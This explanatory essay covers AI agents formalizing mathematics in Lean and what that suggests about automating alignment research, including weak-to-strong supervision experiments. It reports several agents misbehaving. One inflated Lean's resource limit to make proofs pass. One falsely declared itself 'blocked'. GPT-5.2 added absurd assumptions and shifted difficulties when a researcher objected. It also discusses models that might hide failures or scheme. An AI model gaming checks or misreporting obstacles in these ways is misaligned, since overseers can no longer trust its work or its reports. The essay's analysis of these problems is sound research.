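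Ilin and Nugent wrote the theorem statement in Lean by hand, using only definitions from mathlib, so that the agent could not make the theorem trivial by choosing how to define its terms. They then gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a proof from a standard textbook and told it to follow that proof. The proof needed several objects that mathlib either lacked or defined without supporting lemmas, so the agent had to design its own definitions and interfaces.

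The agent produced a complete proof of about 5,000 lines in nine active days, which Ilin and Nugent say would have been impossible a year earlier. People did step in along the way. Lean limits how much computation it spends on a step, and the agent kept raising that limit when proofs hit it, at one point from 200,000 units to 12.8 million. One of the researchers eventually ordered the agent to make everything compile at the default setting. The number of missing proofs went from 3 back up to 24, and the agent recovered by splitting its largest proofs into named lemmas. The agent also tended to declare itself "blocked" until its prompts included a ban on the word.

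One of the two authors, an expert on Lean and mathlib, then spent a week reading the result as library code. The team turned the review into a checklist, and Claude and OpenAI's Codex worked through it for about two weeks before the same expert read the code again.

| Part of the code | First review | Second review |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Dozens of narrow, often unnecessary ones | No noticeable improvement |
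| Intermediate theorems | Mostly too specific to reuse | The agent made every change the expert had requested, but found no useful ones itself |
| Interfaces | Proofs unfolded definitions again and again | Later files cleaner, interface bloated |
| Proofs | Long and hard to follow | Better, but uneven |
| File organisation | Confusing | Fixed |

The agent wrote 62 definitions of its own, and the expert judged only one well made. That one describes how a closed subset sits inside a larger space. Mathlib already had the matching definition for open subsets, along with an interface, which the agent probably copied.

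### Why a bad definition costs later users

The complaints about the other 61 concerned their usefulness, not their logical correctness. The worst example is named `sheafH_filtered_colimit_h1_sectionsFunctor`. It is equivalent to `sheafSections`, which mathlib already contains, and has nothing to do with the filtered colimits or cohomology in its name. The agent probably named it after the place where it needed the definition.

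Besides adding clutter, a duplicate like this can break later proofs. Lean users attach standard facts to a definition, such as the fact that a construction respects addition, and Lean looks these facts up automatically. Facts attached to the new name are separate from those attached to the old one. A later user can prove that the two constructions are equal and replace one with the other, but the attached facts may still not match in the strict sense that Lean requires. When they don't match, the proof fails with some of the most confusing errors in Lean.

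Even a harmless-looking abbreviation can make a proof step fail. The agent defined a term that meant roughly "*n* is less than the dimension of *X*", which mathlib can already express with an ordinary "<". The `simp` tactic chooses its next step based on how a goal is written, so when a goal contains the new term instead of "<", `simp` fails where it would otherwise have succeeded.

These problems multiply as a library grows. In *Mathlib as a source of definitions* (Chow, 2025), an online discussion among Lean users, Oliver Nash gives the example of a lemma with five assumptions, each with two equivalent forms. The lemma has 2⁵ = 32 equivalent versions. If the library contains only one, a user has about a 3% chance of finding the version that fits, and must otherwise convert the assumptions first.

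A definition can also be too narrow. To prove Grothendieck's theorem, the agent had to define "finitely generated subsheaves", which are parts of a sheaf determined by a finite amount of data. The agent defined them only for sheaves of abelian groups on a topological space, which was all the proof needed. The idea also makes sense for sheaves of rings, and on structures more general than topological spaces. A human library designer would have defined the general notion first and derived the special cases from it.

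Someone who later needs the version for rings has to write a second definition, prove how it relates to the first, and transfer every useful lemma to the new one. Ilin and Nugent say this can be harder than redoing everything from scratch, in which case the later user has gained nothing from the agent's work.

### Requests the agent could and could not meet

The agent did well when the reviewer asked for something specific. Several of its theorems assumed a special kind of short exact sequence, a standard device for relating three objects, although they held for every kind. The agent generalised them when the reviewer pointed this out. In other places, it had set out to prove that *x* = *y* but proved only that "if *x* = 0, then *y* = 0", because that was enough for the rest of the proof. It fixed these too, even when the change affected many files. But when the reviewer invited it to look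 for similar cases itself, it made only a few artificial changes.

The agent also struggled with broader requests. Mathlib had a definition of sheaf cohomology but no interface for it, so the reviewer asked the agent to build one. The agent collected its cohomology lemmas in a single file, which made the later files much cleaner. But it added another lemma whenever a later proof needed one, and the file grew to almost 800 lines. A human designer would have looked for a few central properties from which the rest follow. The agent did better with the dimension of a space, a much simpler notion, which suggests it could design a decent interface when the task was narrow enough.

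Ilin and Nugent attribute the difference to whether a request came with a clear test of completion. A program can check that an old name no longer appears, and a reader can quickly see that a theorem has lost an unnecessary assumption. A good definition has to suit future work, so the agent had nothing to check its definitions against. The team also ran a loop that shortened the code as long as it still compiled. This removed redundancy but did not improve the design of the remaining definitions.

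The evidence comes from one theorem, and the only reviewer co-wrote the paper. No human version exists for comparison, so nobody knows how many of the 62 definitions a good graduate student would have got right. The agent was first asked to prove a theorem, not to write a library, although the second round did ask for better design. Ilin and Nugent used the models of spring 2026 in a fairly simple setup, and they limit their conclusion to agents "without a sophisticated harness". The exact ratio of 1 to 61 therefore means little, but the general pattern is more credible because other teams found it in the same months.

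### Why the sphere-packing team discarded the machine's code

Maryna Viazovska proved in 2016 which arrangement of equal balls fills 8-dimensional space most densely. In March 2024, she and Sidharth Hariharan began a project to formalize the proof. *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) describes what people wrote and what the AI added.

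People wrote the central definitions. They defined a packing as a set of centres with a minimum distance between any two, and used this to define density. Some of their decisions don't arise in a proof on paper. Viazovska's proof uses a "magic function" made of integrals along paths in the complex plane. On paper the exact path doesn't matter, because any suitable path gives the same value, but a Lean definition has to specify one. The team chose paths made of horizontal and vertical segments because mathlib had the theorem they would need later only for rectangles, not for more general shapes. Ilin and Nugent's agent rarely managed to choose definitions with later proofs in mind.

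In February 2026 Gauss, Math, Inc.'s formalization system, completed the proof in five days. It worked from the team's definitions and detailed plan, and the code grew from about 20,000 lines to 80,000. Gauss proved several results the team had not yet formalized, including one about moving a path that touches the edge of the region where the functions are defined. It also proved a general theorem about modular forms that the main result did not strictly need.

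But the code was hard to work with. Hariharan and colleagues found many small definitions with little or no interface, most of which a person would have written directly into the proofs. Gauss often repeated a pattern instead of turning it into a lemma. Some of its proofs ran to hundreds of lines, while others proved that 4 = 2 + 2 or reproved special cases of results already in mathlib. Cutting the code to 60,000 lines was harder than generating the proof.

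Avigad and colleagues report that in the spring the team still planned to bring this code up to mathlib's standard, but later gave up and started again. The project aimed to understand the proof better and build a library for related work, and code that people can't easily maintain or reuse does little for either goal. In September 2026, seven months after Gauss finished, Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Claimed to Verify a Proof; A Ph.D. Student Says Work Remains* still described the project as unfinished. Hariharan calls the remaining job "canonising a verification" in his slides for an August talk, *Verification, Formalisation and Canonisation* (Hariharan, 2026).

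### How a wrong definition comes to light

The definitions so far were awkward but correct. Lean will also accept a wrong definition if it is well formed. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) tracked one such mistake while formalizing a logic textbook with agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.3.

The mistake was in a rule for proving that something holds for everything. To show that every *x* has a property, a mathematician usually picks an arbitrary *y* and shows that *y* has it. This works only if the argument assumes nothing specific about *y*, a restriction logicians call the eigenvariable condition. Without it, one could assume that *y* is even and conclude that every number is even.

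This condition comes at the very end of a long definition in the textbook, and the agent left it out. Lean accepted the resulting rule because a faulty system of logic can still be defined, and the team's earlier checks missed the error. The problem first showed when an agent tried to prove a later theorem and kept failing on the cases that involved this rule. The agent could not tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. A human expert can then trace the failure back through the dependencies and restore the missing condition.

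A failed proof does not always lead to a correction. Feng and colleagues report that agents that inherited a wrong statement often worked around it, and later agents built more wrong statements on the workaround. The team sometimes had to undo the whole chain. In *sloplib* (Buzzard, 2026), another online discussion among Lean users, Shreyas Srinivas reports similar behavior in a short experiment with GPT-5.2. The model wrote reasonable definitions for a famous theorem about distributed computing. Once the proofs became difficult, it added absurdly strong assumptions to important lemmas, and when Srinivas objected, it moved the problem elsewhere or changed the definitions.

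Some errors make proofs easier, so they don't show up as failed proofs. Feng and colleagues found statements so loose that unintended objects satisfied them, which made later lemmas trivial to prove. Their system looked for such cases by testing each declaration before trying to prove anything from it, for example by searching for a proof of the opposite. The finished version of the textbook has 4,076 declarations in about 85,000 lines. Experts still spent roughly six person-months on it, tracked more than 600 issues, and rewrote about 30% of the major definitions, implicit assumptions and core theorems.

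The team then turned the result into a test for 17 models, and the best scored 20.3% on formalizing items from the book. The test gives a model the names and outlines of the declarations it must write, and a program then checks whether they are equivalent to the expert-reviewed version. A sensible alternative could fail this check, so the best model may have been wrong on fewer than four-fifths of the items.

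### A theorem as a test of its own definitions

If a wrong definition can make a theorem unprovable, then proving the theorem is some evidence that the definitions are right. The largest example so far is the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The classification lists them as several infinite families plus 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to about 15,000 pages.

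Axiom Math released a Lean version of the classification of finite simple groups in October 2026. According to *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), Axiom's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days, and the project produced about 43.1 million lines of code. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the work exposed a problem in one published argument, which they avoided by taking another route.

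The code must define every group on the list to state the theorem, and mathlib lacks most of the sporadic ones. The relevant definitions take up about 5,600 lines in Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. Kevin Buzzard wrote on Xena in November that he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups carefully. In his view, Axiom's proof is by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

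The reasoning is sound for one type of error. If the code had defined the Monster, the largest sporadic group, as some other group, the real Monster would be missing from the list. The claim that every finite simple group is on the list would then be false and could have no valid proof. But the proof is much weaker evidence that no definition is too broad. The claim would still be true if the list included a group that did not belong there, and it would be trivial if one "family" accidentally included every simple group. The length of the proof makes that extreme case unlikely, but it does not rule out smaller errors of this kind.

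Mathematicians can catch errors of this second type by testing the definitions against known facts. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) constructs 15 of the sporadic groups and eight infinite families, and proves each group's size and that the group is simple. The smallest sporadic group, for example, has 7,920 elements, so a definition that gives any other number is wrong. Two of the infinite families contain different groups of equal size, so Höhn tells these apart by counting the types of elements that have no effect when applied twice.

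Each test a formal definition passes makes an error less likely, but a person still has to compare the definition with the concept mathematicians have in mind. Chow points out that no formal method can settle whether a formal definition correctly expresses an informal concept.

### Code that proves less than the paper claims

A correct proof with good definitions can still prove the wrong theorem. Of the 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, about 38, or one in eight, had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, according to Xena. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only a corollary from the paper, though Buzzard considers that corollary impressive in its own right.

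OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the main theorems. Buzzard's impression is that the company published while some formalizations were still incomplete. He also saw no reason to expect the remaining results to fail his checks, though in many cases nobody had yet carried them out. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how well the model writes definitions, but it shows how misleading the phrase "checked in Lean" can be when nobody has read the statement.

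More mathematicians now need to read Lean for this reason. In *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* (November 2026), Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor advise authors to learn to read Lean statements even if they never write a proof, since reading takes far less time to learn. Their own group practised by asking a language model for two Lean versions of a theorem, one with a subtle error, and trying to find the faithful one. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers formalized by AI, warns that people still need to check whether the formal statements match the originals.

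### How libraries divide the work

When Buzzard started the *sloplib* discussion in February 2026, he asked what would go wrong if AI were free to extend a copy of mathlib. The attraction was speed, because mathlib grows too slowly to state many of the problems researchers would like to try AI on. Buzzard expected proofs ten times too long and unnecessary definitions with no interface. Joseph Myers replied that the excess might compound. If each layer of a theory is ten times longer than it should be, a result that rests on three layers could need a thousand times too much code.

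They also disagreed about how much human work would remain. Buzzard thought people would have to verify the important definitions but that this wouldn't take much time. Chris Henson, who works mostly on computer science, expected it to be laborious, because he already spent a lot of effort checking AI-written definitions against their informal versions. The 5,600 lines behind the classification were still unchecked when Buzzard wrote about them, but that was only about two weeks after Axiom's announcement, so they don't settle the disagreement. They do show that agents can use definitions on a large scale before anyone has checked them.

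Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin had already sketched a library, called "merely true", with no human review. It would accept any code that compiled without `sorry` or new axioms, and delete files that stopped compiling when Lean changed. In *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, thequantummilkman likes the proposal but worries about endless disputes over which changes count as improvements. One remedy would be to score code by its length, style violations and compile time, and accept only changes that improve the score. The post predicts that the highest-scoring code would soon look odd in unexpected ways, and that users would still disagree about the trade-offs.

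People have more control in Tau Ceti, which the Mathlib Initiative and the organisation that develops Lean are incubating with academic and industry partners. People write and review the roadmaps, which lay out the mathematics to formalize and how to approach it, and they write the rubrics for code review. AIs write all the mathematical code and review each other's contributions. A person who finds a mistake can report it but leaves the repair to the AIs.

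Reviewing agents use some of the rubrics to look for statements that are wrong or trivially true, and for changes that only move a difficulty elsewhere. Other rubrics cover generality, reuse and interface design, the areas where Ilin and Nugent found weaknesses. The project is also building a way for human and AI judges to compare reviews, to find out which rubrics work. It is too early to say whether AI reviewers can recognise a well-designed definition more reliably than AI authors can write one.

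Mathlib keeps its human reviewers and a higher standard than Tau Ceti's. Tau Ceti follows mathlib's design decisions and does not submit its code there, but mathlib's contributors may take and rework whatever they find useful. Tau Ceti's founders regard curating and clarifying mathematics as a human activity that belongs in mathlib. They want Tau Ceti to be correct and reusable on a scale human contributors couldn't reach.

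The founders call AI-written definitions "a priori, untrustworthy", and expect trust to grow as more theorems build on them and connect them to other areas. This applies Buzzard's argument about the classification to a whole library, and it has the same weakness with definitions that are too broad. The variety of later theorems should help, because a definition that is too broad for one theorem may make another false. The project is also working on tools to let people audit long chains of definitions quickly.

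### What Lean users want to automate

This division of labour is close to what many Lean users said they wanted. In October and November 2025, Collins, Frieder and colleagues surveyed 31 people with formalization experience for *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (2026). Of the 27 who gave a usable answer about their ideal way of working, about 70% wanted AI to automate core parts of formalization, and 41% mentioned using it to discover proofs. Two-thirds wanted to keep high-level creative or strategic control, and another 15% never wanted to use AI.

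The researchers recruited a small sample, mainly through mailing lists and social media. They also sorted free-text answers into categories, so someone who didn't mention proof discovery may not have objected to automating it. The most common complaint about the tools was unreliability. Since people answered before coding agents became popular among mathematicians, some may now be willing to hand over more work.

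The same team had earlier watched seven people formalize six short problems, three with AI tools and three without. The tools raised the chance of a fully correct answer by about 30 percentage points, with a plausible range of 10 to 50, but had no clear effect on the time taken. Most participants kept control of the direction and used AI to find lemmas or fill in routine code. One participant with little experience left most of the work to AI and solved only one problem. This fits the view that the tools of 2025 helped most when the user could judge their output, though one person's result can't prove it.

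### Whether newer models write better definitions

Agents became better at formalization between spring and autumn 2026. Liehr and colleagues say that they had to design special workflows to formalize their papers in February and March, and that these are now largely unnecessary. They still treat checking a single paper and building a reusable library as separate goals, and stress that code quality matters far more for the library.

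Axiom makes the strongest claim about reuse, and it is describing its own product. In November its *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* announced a formal version of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. The formal version has about 16 million lines, and Axiom calls it the largest "integrated, reusable library" of formal mathematics ever built. Researchers and agents can import its definitions into new proofs, and permanent tags link each declaration to the original text. The agents also had an advantage they lacked with Grothendieck's theorem, because the Stacks Project's human authors had spent two decades choosing general definitions and putting them in order.

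The review of the September proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was less favorable. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, used pairs of AI agents to compare parts of the code with the papers it was based on. The final statement was correct, and none of the differences Asher investigated was a mathematical error. But some intermediate results covered only the special curves the proof needed, while those in the original papers were more general. Ilin and Nugent had seen the same pattern in the spring.

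Poor design may matter less when the main users are other agents. Ilin and Nugent accept that code full of overly specific lemmas can still be useful in a repository that agents search, because an agent can sift through the extra lemmas. Both later contributed to Axiom's classification, where agents completed an enormous proof that depends on thousands of lines of machine-written definitions. The agents could use those definitions, whether or not a mathlib reviewer would have accepted them.

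## Whether the comparison with alignment research holds

The provers' record is evidence about alignment research only if proving theorems resembles that work in the relevant ways. The argument that it does has three premises.

1. In formal libraries, machines supply the proofs while people set or vet the definitions.
2. The cause is that a program can check a proof, while the worth of a definition shows only in later use.
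3. The decisive steps of alignment research resemble definitions.
4. Agents will therefore do the work surrounding the decisive steps, but not those steps themselves.

### Whether people still control the definitions

Recent projects mostly fit the first premise. *Vertex Operator Algebras in Lean* (2026) describes a library about algebraic structures that also appear in physics. The authors chose the targets, definitions and conventions, and agents wrote all the Lean code. *Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI* (2026) presents AutoIP, a library about working backwards from measurements to their causes, as a medical scanner does. Agents have checked all of its roughly 200 entries against the informal mathematics. The human authors have checked only some, including every definition that constructs a new object.

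However, this division of labor is partly a choice. Tau Ceti's policy is to reserve the roadmaps for people and the code for AIs, and most of the Lean users Collins and colleagues surveyed wanted to keep creative or strategic control. Neither fact is evidence that AIs couldn't do the work people keep for themselves.

The division is also shifting. Early contributors to Formal Conjectures, a collection of conjectures stated in Lean, wrote everything by hand. Most recent submissions use AI tools, according to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), although human experts must still review each one. Agents have a larger role in *Lean Pool* (Ilin, 2026), an archive of formalized mathematics that they collect, update and shorten. Automatic style checks and a language model review its definitions. Ilin's reason is that mathlib grows slowly under human review. He also co-wrote the case study in which an expert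 approved only one of an agent's 62 definitions.

A more accurate premise is therefore that people still vet most of the important definitions but write fewer of them than they used to.

### Whether the missing checker is the cause

Some tests for good definitions exist, although Ilin and Nugent blamed their agent's poor definitions on the lack of one. Formal Conjectures encourages contributors to accompany each new definition with test lemmas, which are small proved facts about how it should behave. Höhn similarly used known group sizes to test definitions of the sporadic groups. Automated provers such as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof also regularly try to prove or disprove the statements in Formal Conjectures. People who inspect the results mostly find that the prover has exposed a badly formalized statement.

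These tests catch wrong definitions, but they are much less useful for catching correct ones that are awkward, too narrow or redundant. Those were the main faults in Ilin and Nugent's case, and the second premise still holds for such faults.

The weakness could also come from the models' training data. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) describes the slow last stage in the life of a result, when mathematicians restate it in its natural generality, connect it to related results and absorb it into the standard toolkit. He points out that AI models train on the output of this process. A model trained mostly on finished textbooks is exposed to the definitions mathematicians kept, but seldom to the ones they rejected or their reasons. This could explain why agents reproduce good definitions from mathlib but struggle to design new ones, though Tao doesn't draw that conclusion.

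If the lack of a checker is the whole cause, the weakness should last, but if training contributes, developers could reduce it by training models on drafts, code reviews and the histories of libraries that people have reorganised. The two causes are hard to separate in practice because it is easier to train a model on work that a program can score.

### How proofs change definitions

The argument also treats proving and defining as separate jobs. The philosopher Imre Lakatos (1963) gives a famous example in which they are not. In *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, a teacher and pupils in an imaginary classroom discuss polyhedra, which are shapes with flat faces, such as cubes and pyramids.

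Leonhard Euler had noticed that the number of corners, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, seems always to be 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The teacher offers a proof that goes back to Augustin-Louis Cauchy:

1. Imagine that the polyhedron is hollow and made of thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat on the blackboard. One face is now missing, so the sum for the flat network should be 1.
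2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, which leaves the sum unchanged.
3. Remove the triangles one at a time from the outside, in a suitable order. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one corner and one face. Neither changes the sum.
4. A single triangle remains, with 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

The pupils then look for counterexamples. A cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside it has twice as many corners, edges and faces as an ordinary cube, so it gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. A pupil called Delta replies that a polyhedron is a surface, not a solid, and that the hollow cube is two polyhedra. Another pupil joins two triangular pyramids along an edge, which gives 6 − 11 + 8 = 3. Delta now requires that exactly two faces meet at every edge.

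A square picture frame also meets this requirement. If its corners are mitred, so that each side of the frame has its own four faces, the frame gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. The word "face" also needs a definition, because if the whole front counts as one ring-shaped face and the back as another, the frame has only 24 edges and 10 faces, and 16 − 24 + 10 is 2 again.

Delta offers yet another definition to exclude the frame, a habit the teacher calls "monsterbarring". One pupil sarcastically suggests defining a polyhedron as anything for which the sum is 2. That would end the dispute by making the theorem true by definition, just as a careless condition could make a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem trivially true.

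Cauchy's proof points to a better definition. Its first step, cutting out one face of a rubber shape and stretching the rest flat, fails for a picture frame because of the hole through the middle. The step works for shapes that can be deformed into a sphere, and these form a natural class. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) calls such ideas "proof-generated concepts", which mathematicians sharpen together with the proofs. Later mathematicians replaced the 2 with 2 − 2*g*, where *g* is the number of holes. The frame has one hole, so the formula correctly gives 0.

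If concepts often arise this way, machines that attempt proofs on a huge scale may also be collecting material for new concepts. How often concepts arise this way is disputed. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) accepts that the pupils' term for shapes that satisfy Euler's formula picked out something worthwhile, but objects that Lakatos relies too heavily on proofs and refutations to explain how concepts change.

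### A machine test of Lakatos's idea

Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system*, tested the idea on the same piece of history by checking whether a program could rediscover homology, the algebraic theory that made "number of holes" precise. Their data described spheres and doughnut-shaped surfaces built from triangles. For each surface, the program received the sizes of two tables that record how the corners, edges and triangles fit together, and some standard quantities from linear algebra. It did not receive Euler's sum or any count of holes.

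One agent proposed formulas that fitted the data. A second agent tried to make this harder by changing which surfaces the first agent saw. An automated prover tested each formula, and the first agent earned its largest reward for a formula that was provable and not trivial.

The team measured success by how often the formulas contained the first Betti number, which for these surfaces is twice the number of holes. It appeared in 5.67% of the full system's statements, but only 3.24% when the team removed the reward for provability. It appeared in none of the 750 statements from formula-fitting alone. The full system also produced a statement connecting the Betti number to Euler's sum, as one would hope from Lakatos's account.

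The result is a small success on a prepared problem. People chose the surfaces, supplied the symbols needed to write the answer, and already knew which concept they were looking for. Still, feedback from proofs made a program more likely to find a useful concept, which counts against a sharp division of the work that leaves proofs to machines and definitions to people.

The team also gave the data to commercial language models and asked for a mathematically interesting formula. Without a strong hint, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised homology in 12 of 60 runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra never did. When the prompt suggested looking for "invariants of shape", Fable recognised it in all ten runs and Astra in one. The models' training had covered homology extensively, so their difficulty was in recognising that it applied.

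The failures without the strong hint are weaker evidence than they look, because "interesting" is a vague instruction, and what counts as interesting depends on what mathematicians have found valuable. The failures with the hint are stronger evidence. In a typical one, Astra observed that all the rows of data lie on two parallel lines. This is true and describes the data completely, but it misses the geometry that the prompt had pointed towards.

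### What mathematicians produce

In his 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*, the topologist William Thurston objects to measuring mathematics by its theorems. He thinks mathematicians' real product is human understanding. He complains that the popular picture, in which mathematicians start from definitions, pose questions about them and search for proofs, doesn't explain where the questions come from.

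Thurston's example is the derivative, from calculus. People who know the subject move between thinking of it as the slope of a curve, a rate of change, and the best straight-line approximation near a point. The differences between these ideas tend to disappear when someone translates them into a formal definition, so the definition can be correct and still leave out much of what makes the concept useful. He also expected formalization to be hard partly because its definitions must anticipate future mathematics, which supports the second premise.

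Thurston learned early in his career that neglecting understanding can harm a field. He quickly proved a series of dramatic theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, and within a couple of years other mathematicians were leaving the field. Some told him he was killing it. Thurston thought good problems remained, and he blamed papers that outsiders found hard to follow and his having left others little to gain from joining in. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into explaining his thinking, and sent notes to about 1,200 people.

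Automated researchers could do the same to a branch of alignment research by producing correct results so fast that people stop following the subject. Nobody would then be well placed to judge the next results. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, whose article had prompted Thurston's essay, thought he paid too little attention to reliability. Their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* suggests that his analysis may suit other sciences better, because they have weaker tools for establishing reliability. Alignment research also has weaker tools than mathematics, so his analysis may suit it better too.

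Alignment research has goals besides understanding, though. A method that reliably made models honest would be valuable even if nobody knew why it worked. But without a trusted test of honesty, people may need to understand the method before they can tell that it is reliable.

### Whether the decisive steps in alignment are definitions

The third premise has the least evidence. Most definitions in a formal library encode concepts that people already have. Mathematicians knew what sheaf cohomology was long before an agent wrote lemmas about it, so the agent's task was to express a known idea well. Nobody has an equally clear informal idea of what it would mean for a model's values to carry over to new situations. Alignment researchers would have to develop that idea first, and the evidence from formal libraries doesn't cover that task.

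Poor library design is some evidence that an agent would also be bad at inventing concepts, but it isn't conclusive, even if inventing a concept is harder than encoding one. Besides encoding a concept, a library definition has to work with Lean's automation and follow mathlib's conventions. An agent could be bad at that and still have useful ideas about what honesty should mean for a machine.

Much alignment work is also engineering. A team that wants to make a chatbot less sycophantic has to collect examples, try training methods and check that the model hasn't become worse at other things. This work can matter a great deal without producing a new concept. But the team still has to make small decisions about definitions, such as whether it counts as sycophancy when a model agrees with a user who happens to be right, or when it softens a criticism to be polite.

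The number of research steps that are decisive in the argument's sense depends on how future systems fail. Good engineering may be enough if their failures resemble those researchers can already observe. But if capable models can hide their failures, progress will require working out what would count as evidence that a model has the right goals. Nobody knows yet which situation developers will face, so the premise may hold for some alignment problems and fail for others.

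### Where alignment is worse placed than mathematics

Alignment research has nothing like Lean's kernel. No program can confirm that a claim such as "this model is not scheming" follows from the experiments. Other researchers can rerun the experiments, but they must still judge what the results imply.

In alignment, later steps can also succeed despite a bad definition. When Feng and colleagues' agents left a condition out of a rule of logic, a later theorem became impossible to prove, which helped experts find the mistake. Suppose instead that a team defines honesty as agreement with an answer key. A second team trains a model to score higher, and a third confirms the improvement with new questions graded in the same way. All three steps succeed, but where the key is wrong, a model that has learned the correct answer and still repeats the key's error scores higher than one that gives the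 correct answer. Mistakes like this are one way an assessment could be convincing but badly wrong, as Bowkis and colleagues fear.

Heavy optimisation makes the problem worse. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Tao applies this to mathematics. He thinks AI is especially likely to cause the problem, because it optimises for output that looks satisfactory and so tends to find the gap between a measure and the thing measured. In mathematics, the proof-checking kernel at least limits the gap to questions of meaning and value, but an honesty score has no equivalent check.

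Researchers can partly make up for this by testing their measures on models trained to have a flaw, as OpenAI's Superalignment team planned to do. This works only for flaws that people know how to create, so a measure could pass every such test and still miss a flaw nobody had thought of.

### Three predictions

The conclusion that agents will never take the decisive steps is too strong, because machines already write many definitions, proofs can help generate concepts, and some important alignment problems may need no new concept. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that agents are most useful where an available test closely matches what people want. This narrower claim leads to three predictions.

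1. **Agents will do well when people give them a score.** On a well-specified alignment task with quick feedback, they should match or beat skilled researchers at raising the score. Repeated failure to do so, despite enough time and computing power, would count against the comparison with provers.
2. **Their gains will weaken where the score departs from its target.** An improvement on one honesty test should shrink on a different test that the agents never saw, and shrink further in realistic use. If the gains carried over in full, the worry about proxies would be exaggerated.
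3. **People will remain most useful in choosing the question.** An hour of expert time should help more when it goes into choosing the problem and the measure than when it goes into suggesting methods or running experiments. This prediction would fail if agents with only a broad aim regularly chose problems and measures that experts judged as good as their own. It is also the one most likely to go out of date, because developers may find ways to train models in that kind of judgement.

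## Experiments in which agents improved a given alignment score

Researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme ran two studies in 2026 in which people chose a problem, the data and a score, and agents running Claude looked for training methods that would raise the score. The studies bear on the prediction that agents will do well on alignment tasks when people give them a score. Both teams call such an agent an automated alignment researcher (AAR). The agents beat the human results in both studies, though the people they were compared with worked under tighter limits.

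Jiaxin Wen and Jan Hendrik Kirchner worked on both studies, and all the agents were Claude models, so the two results aren't independent. Other groups can repeat the work because both teams published their code.

### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

The April study addresses weak-to-strong supervision, the problem from the Superalignment team's December 2023 paper, in which a small language model supervised a larger one. The small model represents people, and the large model represents an AI they cannot fully judge.

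The research group EleutherAI describes the set-up in three steps.

1. Train the weak model on a task using correct answers, then have it label new examples. Some of its labels will be wrong.
2. Train the strong model, the "student", on these imperfect labels.
3. Train a second copy of the strong model on the correct answers. Its performance is the ceiling, the best the student could have done with a perfect teacher.

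The score is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Suppose the weak teacher gets 60% of test questions right and the ceiling is 80%. A student that gets 64.6% right has recovered 4.6 of the 20 missing points, for a PGR of 0.23. A student at 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97. A student that copied its teacher perfectly, mistakes included, would have a PGR of 0.

Students can outperform their teachers because a large model has often learned the relevant distinction before this training begins, so the teacher's labels mainly indicate which distinction people want. But a student that trains for too long may also learn the teacher's mistakes.

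EleutherAI's own experiments gave little reason to expect big improvements. Strong students beat their weak teachers on all 21 language datasets where there was room to, but changing the training objective, filtering the labels or relabelling the data did not consistently improve the results. EleutherAI suggested that the basic method might already draw out nearly everything the strong model knew about these tasks.

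### Nine agents working on one score

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The team included Jan Leike, who had co-led Superalignment at OpenAI. The main task for the teacher and student models was to pick the better of two chatbot answers. The teacher had half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the student had 4 billion.

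The team chose the task, the two models, the data and the score. It also supplied tools, working code for earlier methods and a vague starting direction for each agent. The agents then proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their results on a forum. They could send predictions to a server as often as they liked and get back a PGR, but they never received the correct labels directly.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents then reached 0.97 in five days. They worked a combined 800 hours, which cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 per agent-hour.

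Bowkis and colleagues cite this study as an example of the early stage of automation. The later stage would include inventing weak-to-strong supervision and the PGR, as researchers at OpenAI did in 2023.

The agents also relied on PGR scores, which the server could calculate only because the team knew the correct labels. People supervising an AI whose work they cannot judge would not have those labels. EleutherAI had similarly argued that even if a student generalises in the right way, someone needs a more reliable signal than the weak teacher to confirm it. The agents' methods are therefore useful for oversight only if they also work on tasks where nobody can calculate the score.

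### One of the agents' methods

One method, which reached a PGR of 0.78, estimates when the teacher is likely to be wrong and corrects its labels accordingly.

1. The program asks the untrained strong model which answer is better, using several wordings and presenting the answers in both orders. The average gives a first guess, and the spread indicates how stable that guess is.
2. It estimates how often the teacher errs on different kinds of example, such as those where the teacher is unsure or the strong model disagrees. It does this without correct labels, by finding the error rates that best explain the labels the teacher gave.
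3. It combines the first guess with the teacher's label, using Bayes' rule, to get the probability that each answer is the better one.
4. It trains the student on these probabilities instead of the teacher's original labels.
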